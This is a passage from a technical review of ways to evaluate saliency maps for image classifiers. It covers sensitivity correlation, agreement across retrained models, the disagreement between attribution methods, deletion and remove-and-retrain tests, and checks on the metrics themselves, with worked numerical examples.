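$$S^{\text{pred}}_k=\sum_i(1-\Delta P_i)\,m_{ik}, \qquad S^{\text{map}}_k=\sum_i\rho_i\,m_{ik}$$

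Each region gets two scores, one for how much the prediction tends to stay the same when that region is visible, and one for how much the map does. SenC is the rank correlation between the two lists of scores.

Three regions are enough to show the calculation. Suppose there are three masks, each of which hides one region:

| Hidden region | $1-\Delta P$ | Similarity of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 |
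| B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Region A is visible in the second and third masks, so its prediction score is 1.9. B scores 1.4 and C scores 1.3. The map scores are 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.2 for C. A ranks first in both lists, but the order of B and C is reversed, so SenC is 0.5.

Tan also applies the test to the network's weights. This version switches off groups of weights in one layer at a time, instead of hiding regions, to see whether the groups that affect the prediction also affect the map. Both versions use a random map as a control, with an expected score of zero.

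On MNIST, most methods had an average SenC above 0.6 for image regions. Scores were much lower for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. LRP fell from 0.609 to −0.012, and Grad-CAM scored 0.052, about the same as random maps. DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.351. On photographs of German traffic signs, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had the highest scores.

Scores for weights were lower. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients reached 0.32, Guided Backpropagation 0.29 and Grad-CAM 0.14. On CIFAR-10, Guided Backpropagation and LRP each lost 0.27, while DeepLIFT stayed above 0.1. Convolutional layers gave higher scores than fully connected ones.

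Grad-CAM's result on CIFAR-10 contradicts its first place in COSE, where it scored 62.29% with ResNet50 on the same dataset. Image size may be the reason. If Tan computed Grad-CAM from the last convolutional layer, the usual versions of ResNet18 would reduce a 32 × 32 image to a grid of at most 4 × 4 cells, which is too coarse to rank 20 small regions reliably. With a vision transformer and larger ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients were the two best methods in Tan's test.

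Those two methods also received relatively high ratings from 21 people, who judged how well the maps helped them understand the predictions. Tan takes this as support for SenC. But the comparison covers only five methods, and the participants couldn't know what the model used, so their ratings measure plausibility.

The image version of SenC can also be high for a trivial reason. If the hidden pixels take the baseline value, Integrated Gradients gives them a score of zero. The map then changes most when the hidden region had strong scores, so the test is close to an ordinary deletion test. An edge detector could also do well on MNIST, because hiding part of a digit changes both its outline and the prediction. Switching off some of the classifier's weights would reveal this problem, since the edge detector's output would stay the same.

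Tan acknowledges that hiding regions produces images unlike those in the training data, and that the test is slow. With 1,000 images and 5,000 masks each, it needs five million predictions and as many maps for every method. Tan therefore left out LIME and other methods that need many predictions to make a single map.

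## Whether maps agree across retrained and different models

Random weights and COSE's training checkpoints both give the evaluator a worse model to compare with the original. An evaluator can also compare models that are about equally good, and then many users would expect the maps to match. A doctor who sees a different explanation each time the hospital retrains its classifier won't know which one to believe. The test goes like this:

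1. Train several models for the same task, changing one thing between them. This can be the random seed (which sets the starting weights and the order of the training images), the choice of training images, the parts pruned from the network, or the architecture.
2. Check that the models predict about equally well.
3. Compute maps of the same test images with the same attribution method and settings.
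4. Score the similarity of each pair of maps of one image, then average over images.
5. Score some pairs of maps of different images as well, to see how alike two maps are when they should have little in common.

### MeGe and ReCo

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) based two scores on this procedure, mean generalisability (MeGe) and relative consistency (ReCo). They divided each dataset into five parts and trained five networks, leaving out a different part each time, so any two networks shared three quarters of their training images. For each image, they compared the map from the network trained without it with the maps from the four trained on it. The distance between two maps is $\delta = 1-|\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their rank correlation.

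They put a distance in the set $\mathcal S^{=}$ if both networks classified the image correctly, and in $\mathcal S^{\neq}$ if only one did. They ignored images that both got wrong. MeGe is high if the maps of correctly classified images hardly depend on whether the image was in the training set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average distance in $\mathcal S^{=}$.

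ReCo is high if some threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets, with small distances where both networks are right and large ones where they disagree. Let $a(\gamma)$ be the share of the distances up to $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal S^{=}$, and $b(\gamma)$ the share of the distances above $\gamma$ that come from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$. Then

$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_{\gamma}\,\big(a(\gamma)+b(\gamma)-1\big)$$

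Suppose $\mathcal S^{=}$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and $\mathcal S^{\neq}$ contains 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The average of the first set is 0.275, so MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.275) = 0.78. The best threshold is 0.5. Four of the five distances at or below it come from $\mathcal S^{=}$, and both distances above it come from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$, so ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8.

The distance ignores the sign of the correlation, so a map that ranks every pixel in reverse counts as identical to the original. The distance also never exceeds 1, so MeGe can't fall below 0.5. Yet Fel and colleagues report MeGe scores of 0.40 for the gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, which they must have computed differently.

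With the formula as printed, ReCo can depend on a single pair of maps. If 90 distances come from $\mathcal S^{=}$ and 10 from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$, ranked in random order except that the largest comes from $\mathcal S^{\neq}$, a threshold just below the largest gives a nearly perfect score of 90/99 + 1 − 1 = 0.91. Some published scores are as low as 0.02, so the code probably divides by the size of each set, as is usual for such rates, rather than by the number of distances on each side of the threshold.

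Fel and colleagues tested MeGe and ReCo by adding noise to 5, 10 or 30% of a network's layers, or by giving that share of the training images wrong labels. Both scores fell as the damage increased. A standard faithfulness score didn't fall, which makes sense because a map can accurately describe a bad model. MeGe and ReCo therefore measure the model and the attribution method together.

Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much the model matters. They compared ordinary ResNet-18 networks with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. Accuracy was similar, within four points of 78%. RISE, in the table, covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes.

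| Attribution method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

SmoothGrad is among the worst methods on one kind of network and the best on the other, so a low score doesn't show that the method is at fault. The Lipschitz limit doesn't fully explain the improvement, because it restricts the size of the gradient but not how suddenly the gradient changes.

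Fel and colleagues warn that gradient times input and Integrated Gradients can get a good MeGe score merely because they multiply by the image, which is the same for every network. The ReCo score also rests on the assumption that maps should differ when predictions do, and the earlier example of the flamingo and the ibis shows why that can be wrong.

### Retrained models in radiology

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, ran the test on chest X-rays. They call agreement between two trained copies of one architecture repeatability, and agreement between different architectures reproducibility. They trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung), and did the same for pneumonia. The three networks for each condition performed about equally well.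 On pneumothorax, the InceptionV3 networks had areas under the ROC curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.889 and 0.907, and the DenseNet121 had 0.909.

The maps agreed much less. XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions of the image, had the highest SSIM for both repeatability (0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia) and reproducibility (0.487 and 0.754). SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability, at 0.176 and 0.270.

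Arun and colleagues passed a method if its SSIM exceeded 0.5, which they call the midpoint between similar and dissimilar. Only XRAI and Guided Grad-CAM passed for repeatability on pneumothorax, and no method passed for reproducibility. But a score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning, as the earlier SSIM examples showed. They also compared the methods with a stricter standard, networks trained to mark the diseased area directly. The outputs of two such networks had an SSIM of 0.976 on pneumothorax, though mostly blank outputs would score high anyway.

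Other figures in the same study provide a better reference, because they come from the same attribution methods:

| Method and task | Two trained networks, same X-ray | Trained and random network, same X-ray | One trained network, different X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.814 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.565 | 0.314 |
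| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.253 | 0.315 |

XRAI's passing result on pneumothorax seems to mean little. Its maps of the same X-ray from two trained networks were hardly more alike than one network's maps of two different X-rays, and less alike than maps from a trained network and a random one. XRAI's result on pneumonia is more convincing. On pneumothorax, SmoothGrad's maps of the same X-ray from two networks were less alike than one network's maps of different X-rays, perhaps because each network leaves its own texture in all its maps.

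The results also depend on the choice of score and methods. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM maps agreed most closely between architectures.

Arun and colleagues also tested how the maps responded to randomisation and how well they located disease. None of the eight methods met all four criteria. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion for X-rays of bones and joints in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*.

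In 2023, Zhang, Chao and colleagues objected in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* that tests like these show only generic properties of a method, not whether a hospital's own model produces good maps. They proposed scoring a single model by the correlation between changes in its predictions and changes in its maps when the image is altered. They searched for tiny alterations that would reverse the prediction without changing the map. These lowered the average AUC from 0.88 to 0.01, while the SSIM between the maps stayed at 0.76 or higher. No method had a correlation above 0.25.

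The objection is fair, since agreement is a property of a group of models. But Zhang and colleagues chose the image alterations to break the link between prediction and map. Their low correlations prove that such images exist but provide little evidence about ordinary scans.

### Ten versions of each model

In the most detailed recent study, *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, a task without a correct answer. They used 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people. For each of six pretrained architectures, they trained only a small network on top of its visual features, repeating this ten times with different seeds and data splits.

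They then pruned each version by removing grids from the last convolutional layer as long as this lowered the error on the images they wanted to explain. Ten versions give 45 pairs of maps for each of 138 images, and the agreement for an image is the average correlation across its pairs. They also measured intersection over union, the number of pixels in both maps' top 5% divided by the number in either map's top 5%. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.03 on this measure.

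| Architecture | Correlation with people's ratings | The same, with image quality removed | Agreement of Grad-CAM maps | Intersection over union, Grad-CAM | Agreement of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
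| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Agreement within an architecture was high, but the design made this likely. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of the grids of the last convolutional layer. Except for the pruned grids, these were the same in all ten versions, so only the weights could differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their figures measure the stability of the small network on top. Retraining the whole architecture could give much lower agreement.

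To compare architectures, they averaged the ten maps from each and correlated the averages. Grad-CAM maps from the four architectures other than VGG agreed weakly to moderately, and the VGG maps looked different from the rest. LIME maps agreed little. They also tried a masking method, which covers squares of three sizes around each pixel and records the average drop in the predicted rating. This method was so slow that they used only one version of each architecture. Its maps were nearly uncorrelated between architectures, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

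Images on which the maps from the ten versions agreed more didn't have significantly smaller prediction errors. DenseNet161's predictions had the highest correlation with people's ratings, but its Grad-CAM maps agreed the least. Agreement increased with the authenticity rating for Barlow Twins (correlation 0.31) and EfficientNetB3 (0.25).

Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a model's behaviour doesn't show which explanation of it is correct. Suppose that in every photograph of a cat, the ears and the tail are either both visible or both hidden. One model scores two points for ears, another scores two points for a tail, and a third scores one point for each. All three give the same output for every photograph, but when both features are visible, their correct maps are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Someone who knows only that a model predicts people's answers can't tell which of these cues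 people use, however accurate the model is.

### Unreliable maps or different evidence

When the maps of two good models disagree, the attribution method may be unreliable, or the models may use different evidence. The VGG networks did use different evidence. Their predictions correlated more strongly with people's ratings of image quality than with the authenticity ratings they were trained on, and with the effect of quality removed, they barely predicted authenticity. For the other architectures, the study does not settle which explanation is right. The masking maps record real differences in how the models respond, but a model may be responding to the unfamiliar grey square rather than to the loss of what it covers.

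When two models' maps disagree, either the models use different evidence or the maps are wrong. An evaluator can test which by changing the evidence in the image and measuring how the predictions change. Suppose one model's map marks only a cat's ears and another's marks only its tail. If hiding the ears lowers the first model's score by 2 and doesn't change the second's, and hiding the tail does the reverse, both maps are right. If hiding either part lowers both scores by 1, the models use the same evidence and the maps are wrong. Photographs of cats without tails would be better than covering the tails with grey patches, because they look natural. An evaluator could also plant a shortcut in only one model's training data, and would then know in advance how the maps should differ.

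It also helps to measure how much a method's maps vary when the classifier stays fixed. *AtomEx* (2026) does this for an explainer that has to be trained, using three seeds on the same vision transformer and comparing the resulting groups of image regions. Nearly all the groups that counted in favour of the class had a counterpart in the other runs, with an overlap of 0.33 to 0.85, compared with about 0.05 for maps of mismatched images. But some runs divided the same region into different parts.

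Some disagreement also disappears when maps are compared at a coarser scale. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) finds that correlations computed from whole regions of the maps stay stable across training seeds, even though the maps themselves vary.

Agreement between maps needs the same caution, because two models can produce similar maps through different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* compared trained and randomised networks image by image and found almost no relation between the similarity of their maps and the similarity of the calculations behind them, with rank correlations no stronger than 0.19.

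### When methods disagree about one model

Different attribution methods can also disagree about a single model. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, but mostly ignored the exact values because different methods use different units.

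Krishna and colleagues built six measures from these answers. The table applies them to two invented maps with four regions: head, wing, tail and sky. One map is (0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and the other is (−0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1). The ranking ignores signs, and the three highest-ranked features count as "top".

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features that both maps share | 1 |
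| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same sign and position | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole order | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.83 |

So the same two maps agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure.

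KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to masked copies of an image, much as LIME does. On photographs classified by a ResNet-18, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90, and the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The two figures aren't comparable, because LIME and KernelSHAP ranked a few predefined regions per photograph while the gradient methods ranked every pixel.

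Some of the disagreement arises because the methods compute different things. On tables of criminal records, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed. Only the second group multiplies by the input. The linear model from the first section shows the same split. Its gradient map is (3, 1) and its gradient times input map is (0.6, 0.9), and both are correct.

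Practitioners have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, participants who saw such conflicts based their choice on a method's theory or publication date (33%), their own intuition (32%) or the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Krishna and colleagues also asked how participants resolve disagreements at work, and report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules or gave no way of resolving them. Only 14 people answered, two of whom said they would measure faithfulness.

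Choosing the map that most methods agree on isn't safe either, because Zhang and colleagues found that several methods can give consistent maps that are all unfaithful to the model. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives them a way to adjust how much explanation methods disagree when training the model.

### What averaging fixes

Averaging reduces errors that are independent from map to map. If ten maps contain the same pattern plus independent noise, their average has about a third of the noise. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged ten Grad-CAM maps per architecture and the architectures still disagreed, so noise from the seeds can't be the main reason for the disagreement. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the maps share, such as an outline copied from the image.

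Averaging maps over several models changes what the map explains. For the gradient, and for Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, the average of the models' maps is exactly the map of their average output. The ears model and the tail model have an average map of (1, 1), which describes their combined output but neither model alone. This map is useful if the pair makes the predictions together. In the authenticity study, averaging the predictions of all 60 networks raised the correlation with people's ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for the best architecture. Re Depaolini and Hasson then explained the combined model directly by masking, which took several hours per image. LIME was a poor shortcut because its maps correlated only 0.5 to 0.6 with the masking maps.

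Averaging over methods is harder to justify. When each map is scaled to add up to 1, the linear model's gradient map is (0.75, 0.25) and its Integrated Gradients map is (0.4, 0.6). Their average, (0.575, 0.425), measures neither how fast the output changes with each pixel nor how much each pixel adds to the output compared with a black pixel.

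## Whether the marked pixels matter, and whether the scores can be trusted

A saliency map can stay stable under noise, change when the model changes, match the maps of ten retrained copies and still mark the wrong pixels. Faithfulness tests check for this by altering the pixels that a map scores highly and measuring how much the classifier's output changes. Researchers have proposed many such tests. *Unifying VXAI*, which sorts the metrics in 362 papers into 41 groups, lists 75 papers under this group and five under the weight test.

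### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the saliency map, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the probability curve. With a good map, the probability should fall quickly during deletion (a small area) and rise quickly during insertion (a large area).

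Suppose a photograph has four equal regions and the classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.9. The table shows what happens when the regions disappear in two different orders.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, tail, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sky, tail, wing, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The area under the curve between two neighbouring points is their average height times the width of the step, here ¼. A map that ranks the head first has a deletion area of ¼ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30, compared with 0.68 for a map that ranks the sky first. If blanked regions look the same in both tests, the insertion area for the head-first map is also 0.68, because restoring the head, wing, tail and sky in that order gives the scores in the bottom row from right to left.

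The score depends only on how the map ranks the pixels. A map that gives the head 0.9 and the wing 0.1 gets the same score as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

### Infidelity

Infidelity, the error measure in Yeh and colleagues' comparison of plain and smoothed maps, uses the values as well. If $e$ is a change to the image, the formula is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb E_{e}\Big[\big(e^{\top}M(x)-(f(x)-f(x-e))\big)^2\Big]$$

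The first term is the drop in output that the map implies, and the second is the drop that occurs.

For the linear model with weights (3, 1), the gradient map predicts every change in the output exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But many programs first rescale a map to run from 0 to 1, which turns (3, 1) into (1, 0). If $e$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the infidelity becomes $(2^2+1^2)\sigma^2=5\sigma^2$. The deletion score stays the same because rescaling doesn't change the order of the pixels.

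The result also depends on the choice of $e$, because a map can be accurate for slight noise but inaccurate when whole regions are blanked out.

### Images with holes

In a deletion test, the probability may fall merely because the classifier never trained on images with holes.

Results from a 2026 workshop benchmark suggest that this matters a lot. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, scored 11 attribution methods, including a control called Random Direction IG, which replaces the path in Integrated Gradients with randomly chosen ones. These are some of the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, from the supplement to the benchmark:

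| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.320 | 0.055 |
| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 |
| Random Direction IG | 0.149 | 0.082 |

Grad-CAM has the best insertion score of all 11 methods and the worst deletion score, twice as high as the control's. The shape of its map probably explains both results. Grad-CAM marks one compact area, so deleting it leaves the rest of the photograph intact, while deleting the pixels marked by a speckled map ruins the texture of the whole image. In the insertion test, Grad-CAM's area shows a recognisable piece of the object, while a speckled map adds only isolated pixels. Each test therefore partly measures how scattered the map is.

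A gentler replacement for the missing pixels, such as blur or the average colour, makes the holes less strange. A more radical answer is to train a network on images that have holes. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels in each image, for example the top half, with a constant colour.
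3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a network trained after the removal of equally many random pixels.

If the retrained network does much worse, the removed pixels carried information that it couldn't get from the rest of the image. Hooker and colleagues found that after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a retrained network still reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 77% on whole images.

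But the maps explain the original network, not the new one. If a cat's ears and tail always appear together, as in the earlier example, a new network can learn from the tail once the ears are gone. Its accuracy stays high, so a map that correctly shows the original network relied on the ears gets a bad score.

The holes can also reveal the class. A method that outlines the animal leaves a cat-shaped hole in every photograph of a cat, and the new network can learn to recognize that shape. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since testing ten methods at five levels of removal requires training fifty new networks. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) left it out of their comparison in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, partly for this reason and partly because it scores a method as a whole and can't assess a single map.

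In 2022, Yao Rong, Tobias Leemann and colleagues introduced ROAD ("remove and debias") to address leakage and reduce the computation needed. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. For example, if a row of pixels has the values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, the missing values become 0.4 and 0.6 before the noise is added, so that each is the average of the two beside it. ROAD tests the original network without retraining it, which takes up to 99% less computation than ROAR. Filling in pixels works best for small gaps. If the map marks a bird that takes up half the image, the result is a smooth blur, which is also unlike anything in the training data.

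| Test | How it deals with strange images | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion to black | It doesn't | The hole itself lowers the probability |
| Insertion into a blurred image | Blur replaces hard edges | Compact maps have an advantage |
| ROAR | The new network trains on the altered images | The new network may use other evidence, or the shape of the hole |
| ROAD | Neighbouring pixels fill the hole | Large gaps become smears |

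### Evidence that the experimenter planted

Experimenters can test a saliency map without erasing anything if they control what the model has to rely on. Mengjiao Yang and Been Kim did this in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). They cut objects such as dogs out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into scenes from another, so every image had both an object label and a scene label. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, both on the same images.

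The dog's pixels should matter more to the object network than to the scene network, so the test averages the saliency map over those pixels for each network and takes the difference. For example, if the average is 0.6 for the object network and 0.1 for the scene network, the difference is 0.5. An edge detector produces the same map for both networks, so its difference is zero. Yona and Greenfeld's images with two objects use the same idea.

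This is stronger evidence than a deletion curve, but it covers less. It shows whether a method can distinguish two very different models on artificial pictures, but not whether the rest of the map is right or how the method behaves on a hospital's classifier.

In many datasets, the "ground truth" explanations are only regions that people consider relevant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) assembled eight such datasets in *Saliency-Bench*. In the lung scans, the correct region is a nodule that at least half of the radiologists marked. In the set of 37 cat and dog breeds, it is the whole animal, cut out from its background. Agreement with such annotations, like agreement with hand-drawn boxes, measures plausibility. Tests against a dataset with known answers are the largest group in *Unifying VXAI*, with 119 papers, but that group includes both annotated and synthetic images.

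### Why a husky and not another breed?

Each deletion test covers only one class, so these tests don't suit the contrastive maps described earlier. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (final version March 2026) adds four metrics for contrastive questions and questions about whole groups, such as why a picture is classified as a dog.

All four black out the highest-scoring pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of the image, and take the area under a curve. Let $f_k$ be the probability of class $k$, and $\Delta_k$ the amount by which it has fallen. $A$ is the predicted class, $B$ is a rival, and a bar denotes an average over a group of classes. The curve then plots the following:

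| Metric | Example of a question | Quantity on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why one breed and not a rival breed? | $f_A-f_B$ after removal |
| CGC | Why a husky and not other dogs? | $\tfrac12(\Delta_A-\bar\Delta_{\text{other dogs}})$ |
| PGS | Why a dog? | $\bar\Delta_{\text{dogs}}$ |
| CGS | Why a dog and not a cat? | $\tfrac12(\bar\Delta_{\text{dogs}}-\bar\Delta_{\text{cats}})$ |

For CCS, the map shows the evidence for the rival, so removing it should leave the predicted class further ahead. Higher is better on all four. The experiments adapted each attribution method to each question, and covered two convolutional networks, two transformers and three datasets. These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

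| Method | CCS | CGC | PGS | CGS | Ordinary deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 | 5.38 | 46.17 | 36.4 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 42.58 | 32.5 | 14.73 |
| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 41.66 | 31.6 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 33.16 | 26.9 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 27.64 | 23.5 | 18.45 |

Score-CAM is a version of Grad-CAM that weights the grids by their effect on the class score instead of by gradients. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers, ranked first on all four metrics for every model on ImageNet and COCO. Three of the four researchers who developed the metrics also helped invent this method. On ResNet-50, the new metrics produce nearly the same ranking as ordinary deletion, with only two pairs of adjacent methods swapped, so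 they add little when choosing between these five methods.

A control map would expose a weakness in CCS. Suppose the classifier gives "husky" 0.80 and "malamute" 0.10. If a map marks only empty sky, removing the marked pixels changes neither value, but the gap of 0.70 still counts toward the map's score. Subtracting the gap measured before removal would fix this.

The printed formula for PGS also doesn't match the published scores. The groups come from categories with at least five members. Five breeds' probabilities add up to at most 100%, so their average can't fall by more than 20 percentage points, yet the best score is 46.17. The code probably scales the result differently. Until that is clear, the higher scores on PGS and CGS only weakly support the paper's conclusion that explaining a group is easier than explaining a single class.

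### Checking the metrics for consistency

Nobody has an answer key for faithfulness scores either, but a metric can still give itself away by being inconsistent. Tomsett and colleagues tested for this in 2019 with tools from psychology, where researchers check whether several raters who give the same tests reach similar results. They treated the images as raters and the attribution methods as tests, and checked three things:

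- **Agreement between images:** whether the metric ranks the methods in the same order on every image.
- **Agreement between methods:** whether an image that gets a low score with one method also gets a low score with another.
- **Agreement between metrics:** whether two metrics that both claim to measure faithfulness give the same maps similar scores.

For agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

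$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If these are 0.6 and 0.8, alpha is 0.25. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are as good as random.

They applied the checks to four attribution methods and an edge detector, on a small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They measured the average drop in probability as they deleted pixels, starting from either end of the ranking, and the correlation between each pixel's score and the effect of changing that pixel alone. For the correlation, they used the same 100 randomly chosen pixels in every image. For both measures, they replaced pixels with either the dataset's average or random colours.

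The scores varied widely between images and depended on details such as the colour used to replace pixels. The metrics also didn't seem to measure the same thing. The variation between images matters most to someone with a single image, such as a doctor reading a scan, because the method that scores best on average over thousands of images may score worse than another method on that one.

Consistency alone does not make a metric reliable, since a metric that gives every map a score of 7 is perfectly consistent. Anna Hedström, Philine Bommer and colleagues addressed this in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) with MetaQuantus, the framework that produced the reliability scores given earlier for the weight test and its two repaired versions. It tests a metric by making minor and disruptive changes to either the image or the model. After a minor change, which does not alter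 the predictions, the metric's scores and its ranking of the methods should stay the same. After a disruptive change, the scores should be clearly different, and worse than before. MetaQuantus scores each of these four requirements from 0 to 1 and averages the results.

The metric that always returns 7 meets both requirements for minor changes and neither for disruptive ones, so it scores 0.5. The weight test and its repaired versions averaged 0.61 to 0.65, only a little better.

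### Fourteen metrics and three useless maps

A control map is a more direct check because it is known to explain nothing. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues used 14 metrics to score nine attribution methods and three controls: random noise, an edge detector and a fixed bright spot in the centre of the image. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

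None of the six faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three controls low. Two deletion metrics, one that removes single pixels and one that removes patches, ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50. Another metric, which measures whether the probability rises steadily as pixels are restored, ranked the bright spot first on one dataset and last on another. Researchers who report a faithfulness score without controls can't know whether noise would have scored better than their method.

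The other families had problems of their own:

| What the metrics measure | How the controls did |
|---|---|
| Stability | The bright spot came first on max-sensitivity, as it should, because it never moves. The local Lipschitz estimate also rated the edge detector among the best. |
| Response to random weights or a different class | The edge detector and the bright spot did badly, as they should. Random noise did well on the weight test, because it is different every time. |
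| Conciseness | The bright spot did badly, because it spreads over a large area. |

Stassin and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, to look for metrics that duplicate each other. On ImageNet, max-sensitivity and its average-case version correlated at 0.91 for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG-16, so there is little point in reporting both. Two measures of conciseness correlated at 0.94 or more in all three settings.

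No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three settings. The correlations also depended on the colour that replaced the deleted pixels. With white, the single-pixel deletion metric and the metric for steady rises had a tau of −0.67, meaning they put about five out of six pairs of methods in opposite order. With a colour drawn at random from the image's range, the tau was −0.01. Only the patch-based deletion metric ranked the methods much the same way for all four replacement colours, with correlations above 0.85, but it was also one of the two metrics that gave random noise good scores.

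A conflict between occlusion and the weight test, like the one Binder and colleagues found, is less surprising given that even metrics with the same stated purpose disagree.

This leaves a lot of room for choice. *Unifying VXAI* sorts metrics into 41 groups, 18 of which directly address faithfulness. The review started from 1,459 papers and counted only those that proposed a metric or a variant of one. By that count, half of the groups have five papers or fewer, and eight have only one. Few of the metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation.

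### Do rankings carry over to other models and images?

Kowsar and colleagues benchmarked the 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT slices, retinal scans, skin lesions and ultrasound images. They ranked the methods on six metrics (insertion, deletion, infidelity, max-sensitivity and two that gradually restore a blurred image) and averaged the ranks. They left out images the model misclassified.

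SmoothGrad ranked best overall on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, and occlusion on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average rank on ImageNet, 2.67, and the worst on CT slices, 7.78. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is safe to use everywhere and that the model's architecture largely determines which method works best.

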